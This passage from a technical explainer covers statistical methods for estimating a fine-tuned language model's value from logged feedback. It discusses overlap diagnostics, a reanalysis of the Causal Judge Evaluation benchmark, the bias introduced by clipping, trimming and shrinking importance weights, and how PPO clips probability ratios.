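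However, the average weight can be close to 1 even when overlap is poor. The first log has an average of exactly 1.00 but an ESS of 2, and a second C would have raised the average to 1.70. The average also barely changes when the logs lack only rare responses. If they lack only the dangerous advice that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the new model's responses, the expected average is 0.999. An average far from 1 doesn't always mean poor overlap, because wrong logging probabilities can shift it too. Analysts should calculate the average before they self-normalize, because dividing the weights by their average makes the new average 1 whatever the log contains.

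### Extrapolating from the largest weights

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, developed a check that uses the largest observed weights to estimate how much larger the unobserved ones might be. It takes the M largest weights in a log of n records, where M is n/5 or 3√n, whichever is smaller. That means the top 20 of 100 weights, or the top 300 of 10,000. It then fits a *generalized Pareto distribution*, a family of curves for the upper tail of a distribution, whose density at weight w is

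p(w) = (1/c) · (1 + k(w − u)/c)^(−1/k − 1)

Here u is the threshold above which the tail begins, c sets the scale, and k determines how slowly the tail thins out. K-hat is the fitted value of k. The fit is noisy in small samples, so Vehtari and colleagues pull k-hat towards 0.5 as if ten further observations supported that value. With 100 records and 20 weights in the tail, the 0.5 counts for a third of the result.

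The interpretation of k-hat rests on the fact that the average of the m-th power of the weights is finite only if k is below 1/m (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). The variance is therefore infinite if k exceeds 0.5, and the mean is infinite if k exceeds 1. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found importance sampling very stable when k-hat was below 1/3. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimates were still usable if they replaced the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve. Above 0.7, both the estimates and their stated errors were unreliable. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, uses the same limits and adds that a negative k-hat indicates a tail that falls off faster than a Pareto curve.

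Unlike the ESS, k can reveal that the true variance of the importance weights is infinite. The ESS relies on the sample variance, which is finite for any finite sample. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate this with two exponential distributions whose scales differ by a factor of 3, for which k is 2/3 and the true variance is therefore infinite. The sample variance keeps rising as they add draws, and the plain importance sampling estimate still makes large jumps after 100,000 draws.

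In text, k-hat tends to rise with response length. If the log weights follow a normal distribution with a difference of 0.01 nats per token, 10,000 logged records should give a k-hat of about 0.25 for 50-token responses, 0.6 for 200 tokens, 1 for 500 and 1.5 for 1,000. Such weights have finite variance at every length, so a high k-hat on logged text doesn't prove that the variance is infinite, but it does mean that the log is too small for the average to have converged.

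K-hat can indicate that responses are missing if the weights rise gradually towards them. It can't do so for the second log in the table, because every weight there is 0.11 or 2.22 and nothing in those values shows that a separate kind of response has a weight of 70.

### Comparing the logs with new responses

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish logged responses from new ones. Developers mix equal numbers of both, answering the same prompts so that the classifier can't rely on the topic. If q is the correct probability that a response came from the target policy, then

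q = π(y | x) / ( π(y | x) + π₀(y | x) )

and q / (1 − q) is the importance weight. In the running example, q is 10% for A, 69% for B and 98.6% for C, which gives the familiar weights of 0.11, 2.22 and 70. The method doesn't require either model's probabilities, so it also works where these are unknown.

The classifier can use the target policy's own responses. In 100 of these, C appears about 70 times. If C never appears in the log, the classifier can learn that every C comes from the target policy, which the ESS does not show. The best possible accuracy in this example is 90%. For the normally distributed log weights above, it is 69% for 50-token responses, 84% for 200, 94% for 500 and 99% for 1,000.

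A weak classifier may miss a difference that matters to people, so low accuracy doesn't establish overlap. High accuracy can come from a difference that doesn't matter. If fine-tuning changed only the model's bullet symbol, a classifier could be right nearly every time, although readers would probably react to both versions the same way. Developers can remove such differences from the text before training the classifier, or read the responses that it most confidently labels as new. Either way, they have to judge which differences would affect people's reactions. They should also measure accuracy on responses that the classifier wasn't trained on, since a large classifier can memorize its examples.

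A related check measures the distance from each new response to the nearest logged one. A separate network converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Developers can use the logged responses to set a threshold, such as the distance within which 95% of them have a logged neighbour. A new response with no logged neighbour within that distance has no close precedent. In the log without C, about 70% of the new responses would fail this test, and developers could read them to find out what they have in common.

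One close neighbour is not much evidence, though. In the log with a single C, every new C has that same record as its near neighbour, so one person's rating would have to represent 70% of the target policy's output. Counting all the logged neighbours within the baseline distance would reveal this. Texts that differ in a crucial detail can also have very similar embeddings. For example, two medical answers might differ only in whether they recommend 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug, but an expert would rate them very differently.

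### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested several of these diagnostics on real language models. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people converse with anonymous models, and dropped 39 for which the probabilities were faulty or missing. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. There were four others:

- a clone, which was the same model with the same instructions but a different random seed
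- a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters
- the logging model with a new instruction to imagine several answers and select the one that would most improve the user's life
- the logging model with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user

All five answered the remaining 4,961 prompts. They sampled without top-p or top-k truncation, so any overlap failures were practical, not structural.

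GPT-5, not people, scored every response from 0 to 100, and its average score for each policy served as the true value. The estimators relied mostly on scores from a cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano. They used GPT-5's scores for 5% to 100% of the logged responses to learn how to convert the judge's scores into GPT-5's, a step called calibration. Landesberg and Narayan ran each estimator 1,250 times with different numbers of prompts and GPT-5 scores, and measured what share of the ten pairs of policies it ranked correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

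| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized IPS | 38% | 0.160 |
| IPS with stabilized weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | 91% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, uncalibrated judge | 91% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated judge | 92% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized, calibration includes response length | 94% | 0.026 |
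| Direct method, calibration includes response length | 94% | 0.026 |

The direct method did best, with 94.4% against 94.1% for the doubly robust estimator. With raw weights, the doubly robust correction made results much worse than no correction. Stabilizing the weights removed most of the harm, but the correction still added no useful information.

The raw weights for the three changed models ranged from 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10² across the benchmark, and the ESS was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the records. The ESS for the clone, the test with identical models mentioned earlier, should have been 100% but was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the difference to errors in the probabilities, such as rounding and inconsistent results from the commercial service that ran the models. If the clone's log weights were normally distributed, an ESS of 26% would mean a typical weight was wrong by a factor of about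 3.

Even this test can't detect every error. If a service sampled text at a temperature of 0.7 but reported probabilities for a temperature of 1, the error would cancel out when the two models are identical but not when they differ.

To stabilize the weights, Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with smoother ones that depend on the judge's score and average 1. The ESS of the three changed models rose to between 82% and 95%, but IPS ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. They had expected the higher ESS to make IPS work and call its failure their main surprise.

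### Target-typicality coverage

Their explanation is that the logging policy rarely visited the region where the target policy's responses are concentrated. They measure this with *target-typicality coverage* (TTC), calculated as follows:

1. Let the target policy answer the prompts, and calculate each response's surprisal under the target policy, which is the average negative log probability of its tokens.
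2. Find the value that 90% of these responses do not exceed. All responses with a surprisal up to this value form the typical region, T.
3. Calculate the share of logged responses that fall within T. This share is the TTC.

The calculation doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities. The TTC was 49% for the model with the new instruction, 26% for the unhelpful model and 19% for the larger model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against IPS when the TTC is below 70%. They set this threshold for using about 5,000 records to detect a difference of about 0.02 between policies.

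They support the explanation with a lower bound on the standard error of IPS:

SE ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the target policy's responses that fall in T, which is 0.9 by construction, and β is the TTC. σ is the smallest standard deviation of reactions to any single response in T. χ² measures the mismatch between the two policies inside T, and equals the variance of the weights there after dividing them by their average. The variance of a weighted outcome is at least σ² times the average of w², where responses outside T count as zero. That average is (α² / β)(1 + χ²). Multiplying it by σ², dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

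In the running example, T consists of B and C, so α is 0.9 and β is 0.10. The coverage factor α/√β is 2.8 and the mismatch factor √(1 + χ²) is 2.5, so together they multiply the standard error by 7. The measured TTC is 10% for the log with one C and 9% for the log with none. Both are far below the threshold, so TTC detects the overlap failure that the ESS misses.

A small change to the example makes the TTC miss the mismatch. Suppose the logging policy produces A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, while the target policy produces A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time. C alone doesn't account for 90% of the target policy's output, so T also includes A and therefore contains every logged response. The TTC is 100%, although C makes up 70% of the target policy's responses and only 1% of the logs. The bound again multiplies the standard error by 7, this time entirely because of mismatch.

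### Does low coverage explain the benchmark?

Landesberg and Narayan report the total factor by which the bound inflates the standard error for each policy. They do not report the mismatch factor, but it equals the total divided by α/√β.

| Target policy | TTC | Reported inflation | Coverage factor | Implied mismatch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| New instruction | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
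| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Low coverage accounts for little of the inflation. Collecting 1.6 to 4.3 times as many records could offset its factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but offsetting the mismatch factors would require about 130 to 2,200 times as many. The model with the new instruction has the best coverage of the three changed models, yet by far the greatest inflation.

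By Landesberg and Narayan's own figures, most of the problem is weight concentration within the typical region, although they write that it is "not weight concentration but *coverage*". They also restate the bound in an appendix in terms of the effective sample size (ESS) inside that region. For the model with the new instruction, they report that stabilization raised the ESS more than 3,000-fold on the full set of prompts. The original ESS was therefore at most 1.7 of the 4,961 records, which means one or two responses had almost all the weight. The ESS of 0.6% they give elsewhere is an average over different experimental settings.

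Part of the mismatch may also be spurious. The clone has a mismatch factor of 1.9 where the true value is 1, so errors in the probabilities must have produced the difference. Its TTC of 79.6% is also suspicious, because a region that contains 90% of a model's responses should contain about 90% of an identical model's responses. The paper acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of faulty probabilities and poor coverage.

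The bound doesn't explain why IPS failed after stabilization. Its proof applies to the true weights, which stabilization replaces with weights that have a much smaller variance. The proof also counts only the variation in reactions to the same response. The estimators in the benchmark multiplied the weights by calibrated scores from a judge running at temperature zero. Those scores should hardly vary for a given response, so the guaranteed minimum for these estimators is close to zero.

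A simpler explanation is that the stabilized weights were nearly equal and so contained little information about the target policy. The unhelpful model's ESS of 85% means that the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43 around their average of 1. With such weights, the IPS estimate differs from the plain average of the logged outcomes by at most 0.43 times the outcomes' standard deviation.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) provides the missing figures from a reanalysis of a small public sample of the benchmark. GPT-5's scores for the logged responses had a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so the stabilized estimate for the unhelpful model could hardly fall below 0.65. On 20 prompts that both models answered, GPT-5 scored the unhelpful model 0.645 lower on average, which suggests a true value near 0.1. GPT-5 also gave 61% of the logged responses the same score, 0.85. Weights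 that depend only on GPT-5's score must be equal for all of those responses, which raises the ESS without adding evidence.

The ranking results fit this explanation. The unhelpful model is in four of the ten pairs. An estimator that always placed it last and ordered the others at random would rank 70% of pairs correctly on average. IPS with stabilized weights ranked only 47% correctly, so it often failed to place last even a model told to mislead its users. The typical errors in the results table exclude the unhelpful model. The other policies have similar values, so an estimator can achieve an error of 0.025 by returning roughly the logging policy's value for each. The 38% for self-normalized IPS is below chance, which suggests a systematic error. All the runs used the same logged responses, so a few very large weights could have distorted many runs in the same direction.

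The usual thresholds would have given the wrong answer both before and after stabilization. Landesberg and Narayan suggest requiring an ESS of at least 30% and a tail index equivalent to a k-hat below 0.5. The clone fails both tests with raw weights, despite being the same model as the logging policy, and all four policies pass both with stabilized weights. A TTC threshold of 70% separates the clone from the changed models, but any threshold between 50% and 79% would have done the same, so the benchmark provides little evidence for choosing 70%.

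A simulation in the same paper shows that IPS can fail even with exact probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. With medium and large differences between the policies, the TTC fell from above 80% to below 1% as the sequences grew longer, and the error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. They conclude that no estimator could overcome this limit, but the simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so the other tokens only added noise to the weights. Anyone who knew this could have calculated the weights from the first token alone and obtained a precise estimate from the same logs.

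### Checking the direct method

The direct method uses no weights, but it still depends on overlap because it is calibrated on the logging policy's responses. For the unhelpful model, calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average, which is a large error. The model still came last because it was so much worse than the others.

Landesberg and Narayan check for overlap failure by collecting 50 to 200 trusted ratings of the target policy's own responses and testing whether the average prediction error is zero. The unhelpful model failed this test, and the other three passed. Another warning sign, which needs no new ratings, is the share of new responses whose judge scores lie outside the range seen in calibration. They suggest a limit of 5%. In a second experiment, on computer programs that passed or failed a set of tests, 31% of an unhelpful model's answers had scores below the logging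 policy's tenth percentile, where there were few calibration examples. The predictions for that model were too high by 0.28.

An average error of zero can hide errors in opposite directions for different kinds of response. The benchmark also does not show how well the direct method would predict human reactions, because the judge and GPT-5 come from the same company and received identical scoring instructions, so they may agree with each other more than either agrees with people. The documentation for the paper's software, *CJE*, describes the result as "a model-reference study, not human validation". The current version evaluates only responses that each policy generated itself, and refers anyone who wants to reweight another model's logs to an old release that is no longer being developed.

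## What do clipping and trimming do to an estimate?

A few very large weights can determine an estimate. In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) estimated how joining a 401(k) retirement plan affects an American household's financial assets. Two records with weights of about 31 and 98 dominated the doubly robust estimate, which was a loss of $13,042. Removing the direct influence of such records, with a small correction, changed the estimate to a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research, and cut the standard error from $16,223 to $2,471.

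Clipping and trimming both reduce large weights in this way. In logged feedback, however, the large weights belong to the responses that the fine-tuned model writes much more often than the old one did, so reducing them removes part of the new model's behaviour from the estimate. (Training algorithms also clip probability ratios, but they do so to limit how far each update moves the model.)

### The bias of clipping

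Clipped IPS replaces every weight above a cap M by M:

V̂(M) = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M) · rᵢ

Under overlap, the full weights give the policy value on average. Clipping subtracts w − M from each weight above the cap, so the expected estimate is

E[ V̂(M) ] = V(π) − E[ (w − M)₊ · r ]

where (w − M)₊ means w − M for weights above the cap and zero for the rest. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, derives the same bias as an integral over the region where the target probability is more than M times the logging probability.

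In the running example, the weights of A, B and C are 0.11, 2.22 and 70. A cap of 10 affects only C, which makes up 1% of the logs and has a mean outcome of 0.9. C now counts as 10% of the target policy's output instead of 70%, which lowers the expected estimate by 0.01 × (70 − 10) × 0.9 = 0.54, from 0.80 to 0.26.

The other 60% has disappeared from the estimate. This *lost share* is the average excess weight:

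L(M) = E[ (w − M)₊ ] = 1 − E[ min(w, M) ]

When responses are long, a cap that looks ordinary can remove nearly all of the target policy's probability mass. In the earlier example, where the two models differ by 0.01 nats per token and the log weights follow a normal distribution, capping the weights at 10 removes 1% of that mass for 50-token responses, 28% for 200 tokens, 70% for 500 and 93% for 1,000.

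### Why the zero of the rating scale matters

If no outcome is negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. It therefore penalizes a new model for writing responses that the old model rarely wrote, no matter how much people like them. The old model's weights are all 1, so a cap above 1 leaves its estimate at 0.513. A developer who compared that with the new model's clipped estimate of 0.26 would keep the old model even though it is worse.

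Clipping in effect gives the lost 60% a rating of zero, just as IPS does for responses the logging policy can't write, so the direction of the error again depends on where the scale starts. Adding a constant c to every rating raises the true value by c but the expected clipped estimate by only 0.40c, because the clipped weights average 0.40. Subtracting 1 from every rating makes the true value −0.20 and the expected clipped estimate −0.14, so the same cap now overstates the value.

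Self-normalization removes this dependence. Dividing by the average clipped weight gives 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65 on the original scale and −0.14 / 0.40 = −0.35 on the shifted one, which differ only by the shift of 1. The estimate is still biased because it effectively gives the lost responses the average rating of what remains. It is too high if people like the lost responses less than the rest, and too low if they like them more. If people gave C only 0.2, the true value would be 0.31 and the self-normalized clipped estimate would approach 0.475.

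### Trimming answers a different question

Trimming sets the weight of a record to zero instead of reducing it to the cap. If we drop C and renormalize, the estimate converges to

(0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.6) / 0.30 = 0.567

This is a poor estimate of the fine-tuned model's full value of 0.80, but it exactly equals the model's value on A and B alone. It is also the value a real system would have if it discarded every C and drew again. That system would beat the old model's 0.513 but lose most of the gain from fine-tuning.

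Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate aims at the *estimand*, and trimming changes it. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) acknowledge this in the title of their paper, *Moving the Goalposts*. They study comparisons of treated and untreated people, using the *propensity score* e, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. Dropping people with scores near 0 or 1 leaves fewer records but removes those for whom the effect is hardest to estimate. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the most precise estimate comes from keeping scores between α and 1 − α, where α solves

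1 / (α(1 − α)) = 2 · E[ 1 / (e(1 − e)) | α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α ]

1 / (e(1 − e)) measures how much a person adds to the variance, so the rule drops anyone who adds more than twice the average of those who remain. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so researchers can't use it to choose a sample that gives the result they want. For many distributions, keeping scores from 0.1 to 0.9 is nearly optimal, and *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) describes this 10% rule as typical practice.

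Trimming can discard most of a sample. In well-known data on a job training programme, the optimal rule kept only 312 of 2,675 people. Crump and colleagues calculate that this cut the variance by a factor of 160,000, which they take as a sign that the effect on everyone was essentially impossible to estimate. They do not claim that the remaining 12% are of special interest, and they advise reporting the precise estimate for this subgroup alongside the imprecise one for the whole population.

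For text, the counterpart of the propensity score is the probability, according to an ideal classifier, that a response came from the target policy, which is w / (1 + w). The 10% rule keeps records with weights from 1/9 to 9, so it keeps B, drops C, and barely keeps A, whose weight is exactly 1/9. For estimating a policy's value, only the upper limit is useful, because records with small weights add very little variance.

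If the logs cover many prompts, trimming can also change the mix of prompts. Prompts that the new model nearly always answers with a C drop out almost entirely, while prompts that it still answers like the old model keep their full weight. Developers can avoid this by renormalizing within each prompt where there are enough records, or by trimming whole prompts and listing the ones they removed.

### Other ways to reduce weights

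*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) shows that results can be sensitive to the cutoff used for trimming. It proposes *overlap weights*, which have no cutoff. Each treated person gets the weight 1 − e and each untreated person the weight e, where e is the person's probability of being treated, so the people who could easily have been in either group count most. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, these weights give the estimate with the smallest large-sample variance in the class the paper studies, which includes standard inverse-probability weights and trimming.

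A logged response would get the weight w / (1 + w), which is always below 1. In medicine, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky consider the resulting population important in its own right, because its patients currently receive either treatment in substantial proportions. The equivalent for a fine-tuned model is text that both models write often. Fine-tuning changed this text the least, so developers are usually least curious about it.

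*Power weights* replace w by w^β, with β between 0 and 1. A β of 1 leaves the weights alone, and a β of 0 makes them all equal, which gives the plain average of the logs. After normalization, the estimate describes a policy between the two models, with probabilities proportional to π₀^(1−β) · π^β. (Researchers use a similar flattening setting when they correct reward models.)

*Mixture weights* divide the target probability by a blend of the two policies:

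π / (a·π + (1 − a)·π₀) = w / (a·w + 1 − a)

Another way to limit the weights is to divide the target policy's probability of a response by a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, with weight a on the target policy and 1 − a on the logging policy. No weight can then exceed 1/a, so a = 0.1 has much the same effect as a cap of 10 without the abrupt cutoff. If all the records came from the logging policy, these weights bias the estimate, as clipping and trimming do. But if a randomly chosen 10% of the records are rated responses from the target policy, the weights with a = 0.1 are correct for the combined log, and inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is unbiased with no weight above 10.

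*Shrinkage* was designed for the doubly robust estimator. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, looked for the weights that minimize an upper bound on the average squared error. A bound that assumes nothing about the outcome model leads to ordinary clipping, min(w, λ), which gives a common habit a theoretical basis. A bound that takes the outcome model's accuracy into account leads to a smooth formula:

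λw / (w² + λ)

A λ of zero removes the weighted correction and leaves the direct method, and a very large λ restores the full weights. Under the smooth formula, the adjusted weight rises until w reaches √λ and then falls, so the most extreme records have almost no influence. With λ = 100, B has an adjusted weight of 2.1 and C has 1.4.

With normalized weights, each method estimates the value of a policy other than the one being evaluated. The table shows how often that other policy writes C and the value the estimate converges to.

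| Method | Weight of a logged record | Share of C | Self-normalized result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | w | 70% | 0.80 |
| Clipping at 10 | min(w, 10) | 25% | 0.65 |
| Mixture, a = 0.1 | w / (0.1w + 0.9) | 24% | 0.64 |
| Power, β = 0.5 | √w | 16% | 0.59 |
| Smooth shrinkage, λ = 100 | 100w / (w² + 100) | 5% | 0.58 |
| Trimming above 10 | w, or 0 if w > 10 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Overlap weights | w / (1 + w) | 6% | 0.56 |

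All of the reduced estimates are too low here because people like C best. If they disliked it, all would be too high.

### Choosing a cap

A lower cap reduces the estimate's variance but increases its bias. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that the estimate has no bias without a cap, though its variance may be infinite, and that a cap of zero always gives an estimate of zero. The next table gives the figures for clipped IPS with 100 records. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

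| Cap | Lost share | Expected estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 35 | 35% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 70 or more | 0% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best cap for these 100 records is about 35, but the typical error is still 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the estimate useless for most decisions. Clipping can't supply the missing evidence about C.

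A fixed cap also stops the estimate from improving as the log grows. With 10,000 records and a cap of 10, the standard error is 0.01, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.28, far below 0.80. In simulated rankings with up to a million records, London and colleagues found that more data reduced the error of self-normalized estimators without a cap, but not the error of estimators with fixed caps.

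Ionides therefore lets the cap M grow with the number of records n. The bias disappears as the cap rises, and the variance is at most M/n times the target policy's average squared outcome. Any cap that grows without limit, but more slowly than n, sends both the bias and the variance to zero, even if the weights have infinite variance. Ionides recommends √n as a general choice. In a test with two bell curves and 1,000 samples, this cap did almost as well as the best possible one.

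The √n rule describes how fast the cap should grow with the number of records, and it can be a poor guide to the best cap for a particular log. In the running example, it gives a cap of 10 for 100 records, which reduces the typical error from 0.63 without clipping to 0.55. For 1,000 records, it gives a cap of 32, which raises the typical error from 0.20 to 0.36. From 4,900 records on, the cap is at least 70 and has no effect.

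Weights with heavier tails need a higher cap, because so much of the target policy's output lies in the tail that a low cap adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. If the weights have a tail index k between 0.5 and 1, so that their variance is infinite, the calculations in *Truncated Importance Sampling* imply that the best cap grows like n^k. With k = 0.8 and 10,000 records, that is about 1,600, up to a constant factor, instead of √n = 100.

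Another approach is to estimate the error at each possible cap from the logs and choose the cap with the smallest. Ionides gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error, but its bias part can fail badly when few records lie above the cap. The estimated squared bias is an average, over pairs of records, of the product of the amounts clipped from each. In a log with a single C, caps between 2.22 and 70 clip only that record, so every product is zero and so is the estimated squared bias. The rule then picks the cap with the lowest variance, 2.22, which gives an estimate of 0.19. The estimated squared error is right on average only because a few other logs contain several Cs.

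Su and colleagues also choose λ by adding a squared bias bound to an estimated variance. In tests on ranked search results, their method's average squared error was lower than the ordinary doubly robust estimator's by a factor of at least 1.5. Choosing λ with knowledge of the true answer reduced the error much further, so the method's weakness was in how it chose λ.

For language models, we can bound the bias of clipped IPS without relying on rare logged records. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed the lost share, which we can estimate from new responses by the target policy. This bound is conservative because it covers the case where everyone would have given the lost responses the top rating.

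Because every method of choosing a cap can fail, an evaluation should report results for several caps. Ma and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against the threshold, and their 401(k) estimates were stable for propensity cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.10. In the running example, the self-normalized estimate rises from 0.61 at a cap of 5 to 0.65 at 10, 0.75 at 35 and 0.80 at 70. A steady rise means that the estimate depends on the clipped records. A flat line is weaker evidence, because the estimate also stays at 0.57 for every cap above 2.22 when the log contains no C.

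### Clipping a doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator uses weights only to correct the outcome model's errors, so clipping might seem less harmful there. With any reduced weights ŵ, its expected value is

V(π) + E[ (w − ŵ) · (m̂(x, y) − m(x, y)) ]

Clipping and trimming reduce the weights that correct the outcome model's error, so part of that error stays in the estimate, in proportion to the weight removed. They remove the most weight from responses that the target policy produces much more often than the logging policy did, and the outcome model had the fewest training examples of those responses.

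Suppose again that the outcome model is right about A and B but predicts 0.6 for C instead of 0.9. The direct method returns 0.59. The full correction adds 0.01 × 70 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives the true value of 0.80. With a cap of 10, the correction adds only 0.03, which gives 0.62. The other reduced weights in the table of methods give results between 0.59 and 0.62. With the cap of 10, the estimator relies on the outcome model alone for 60% of the target policy's output, all of it C. The doubly robust estimator that Landesberg and Narayan tested on real language models also effectively reduced to its outcome model. Clipped IPS is the special case of the capped estimator in which the outcome model predicts zero for everything.

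Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated studies of treatments. They generated 10,000 records per dataset with a true effect of zero and trimmed comparison records with extreme propensity scores. When the outcome model was right, 95% confidence intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. When the outcome model was wrong but the propensity scores were right, the intervals contained the truth 71% of the time with a trimming threshold of 0.05 and 34% with a threshold of 0.10. A doubly robust estimator is meant to remain reliable if either the outcome model or the propensity scores are right, but trimming removed this protection when the outcome model was wrong.

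Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) view trimming more favourably in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*. In their simulations of 500 people with poor overlap and a true effect of 1, a doubly robust estimator with a wrong outcome model and a correct propensity model had a typical error of 2.11. Trimming reduced it to 0.19. But every simulated person had the same treatment effect, so the effect among the people who remained after trimming was also 1, and changing the estimand added no error. Making the equivalent assumption about a fine-tuned model would defeat the purpose of the evaluation, because fine-tuning is meant to produce responses that people like better than the old ones.

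Their results also show that leaving the weights untrimmed isn't safe. When both models were correct but overlap was poor, the untrimmed doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the outcome model alone, because the weights added noise to an estimate that was already accurate. When both models were wrong, trimming reduced the error only from 1.07 to 0.86, and nearly all of the remaining error was bias.

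Ma and colleagues propose a way to keep the original estimand. They fit a curve to the relation between the propensity score and the quantity being averaged, use it to estimate what the trimmed records would have contributed, and add this back. Coverage returned to between 94% and 95%, whichever model was wrong. The method assumes that the relation stays smooth up to the point where overlap disappears. In their two studies of staggered policy changes, it replaced at most 3.3% of the comparison records in any group and period. If a log contains only A and B, the method can't estimate results for C, because there is no trend to extend.

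A better outcome model would help more than a better cap. Su and colleagues found that with shrunken weights, the best way to fit the outcome model was often to weight each training record by w², which concentrates the fit on what the target policy writes. They also compared clipping with the smooth formula in 108 test conditions, using the best λ for each. With fitted outcome models, clipping was significantly better in 49 to 58 conditions and the smooth formula in 28 to 30. When the outcome model predicted zero for everything, the smooth formula was better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21. One might expect the reverse, because the smooth formula was derived from the bound that improves with a good outcome model.

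### What to report

Anyone who publishes a clipped or trimmed estimate should state how much of the target policy's output it leaves out. For clipping, this share is the average of 1 − M/w over the target policy's new responses to the prompts, where w is a response's weight, M is the cap, and responses with weights below the cap count as zero. In 100 new responses from the running example, about 70 are C, and each contributes 1 − 10/70 = 0.86, which gives 60%. For trimming, it is the share of new responses with weights above the cutoff, here 70%. If the models' probabilities are unavailable, a classifier that separates new from logged responses can supply approximate weights.

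This calculation gives the expected loss, but the actual log may have missed more by chance. A second figure, 1 minus the average weight used in the log before normalization, includes what was missed by chance. For a log with one C and a cap of 10, both figures are 60%. For a log without C and a cap of 70, the expected loss is zero because the cap removes nothing, but the second figure is 70%.

The effective sample size should come from the original weights. In the log with one C, it rises from 2 before clipping to 11 with a cap of 10 and 20 after trimming, even though both changes move the estimate away from the fine-tuned model. Landesberg and Narayan's procedure for stabilizing weights has an optional last step that pulls all the weights towards 1 until their variance is within a limit, which is 1 by default. With that limit and an average weight of 1, the effective sample size is always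 at least half the number of records, whatever the overlap.

For the running example, a complete report would include the self-normalized estimate of 0.65 with a cap of 10, its range of 0.61 to 0.80 for caps from 5 to 70, and the fact that the cap of 10 leaves out 60% of what the new model writes, all of it worked explanations.

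## What does clipping do while a model is being trained?

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) for simulated robots and video games, and developers later adopted it for language models. Like clipped IPS, PPO clips a ratio of probabilities, but the ratio and the effect of clipping it are both different.

PPO works in rounds. The current model writes a batch of responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The algorithm then updates the model several times on that batch before discarding it. After the first update, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO compares the two versions through what we can call the *batch ratio*:

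ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_batch(token | text so far)

Each token also has an *advantage* A, which is positive if the response scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the band to the nearest edge. With ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to tokens outside it. The *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the objective fastest.

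| Response | Batch ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (A = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| Good (A = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |
| Bad (A = −1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The gradient is zero when the minimum is the clipped term, because that term stays constant as ρ changes. This happens when the model has moved in the desired direction by more than the band allows. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and training can correct the mistake. Inside the band the two terms are equal, so there is always a gradient.

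Where clipping doesn't remove the gradient, it is ρ · A times the gradient of the token's log probability, so ρ acts as a weight. PPO sets that weight to zero in two of the four cases, which is closer to what is called trimming than to what is called clipping when weights are used in estimates.

### Why the ratio can leave the band

Schulman and colleagues write that clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside the band. Clipping does not bound the ratio, and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that it does not bound the KL divergence either.

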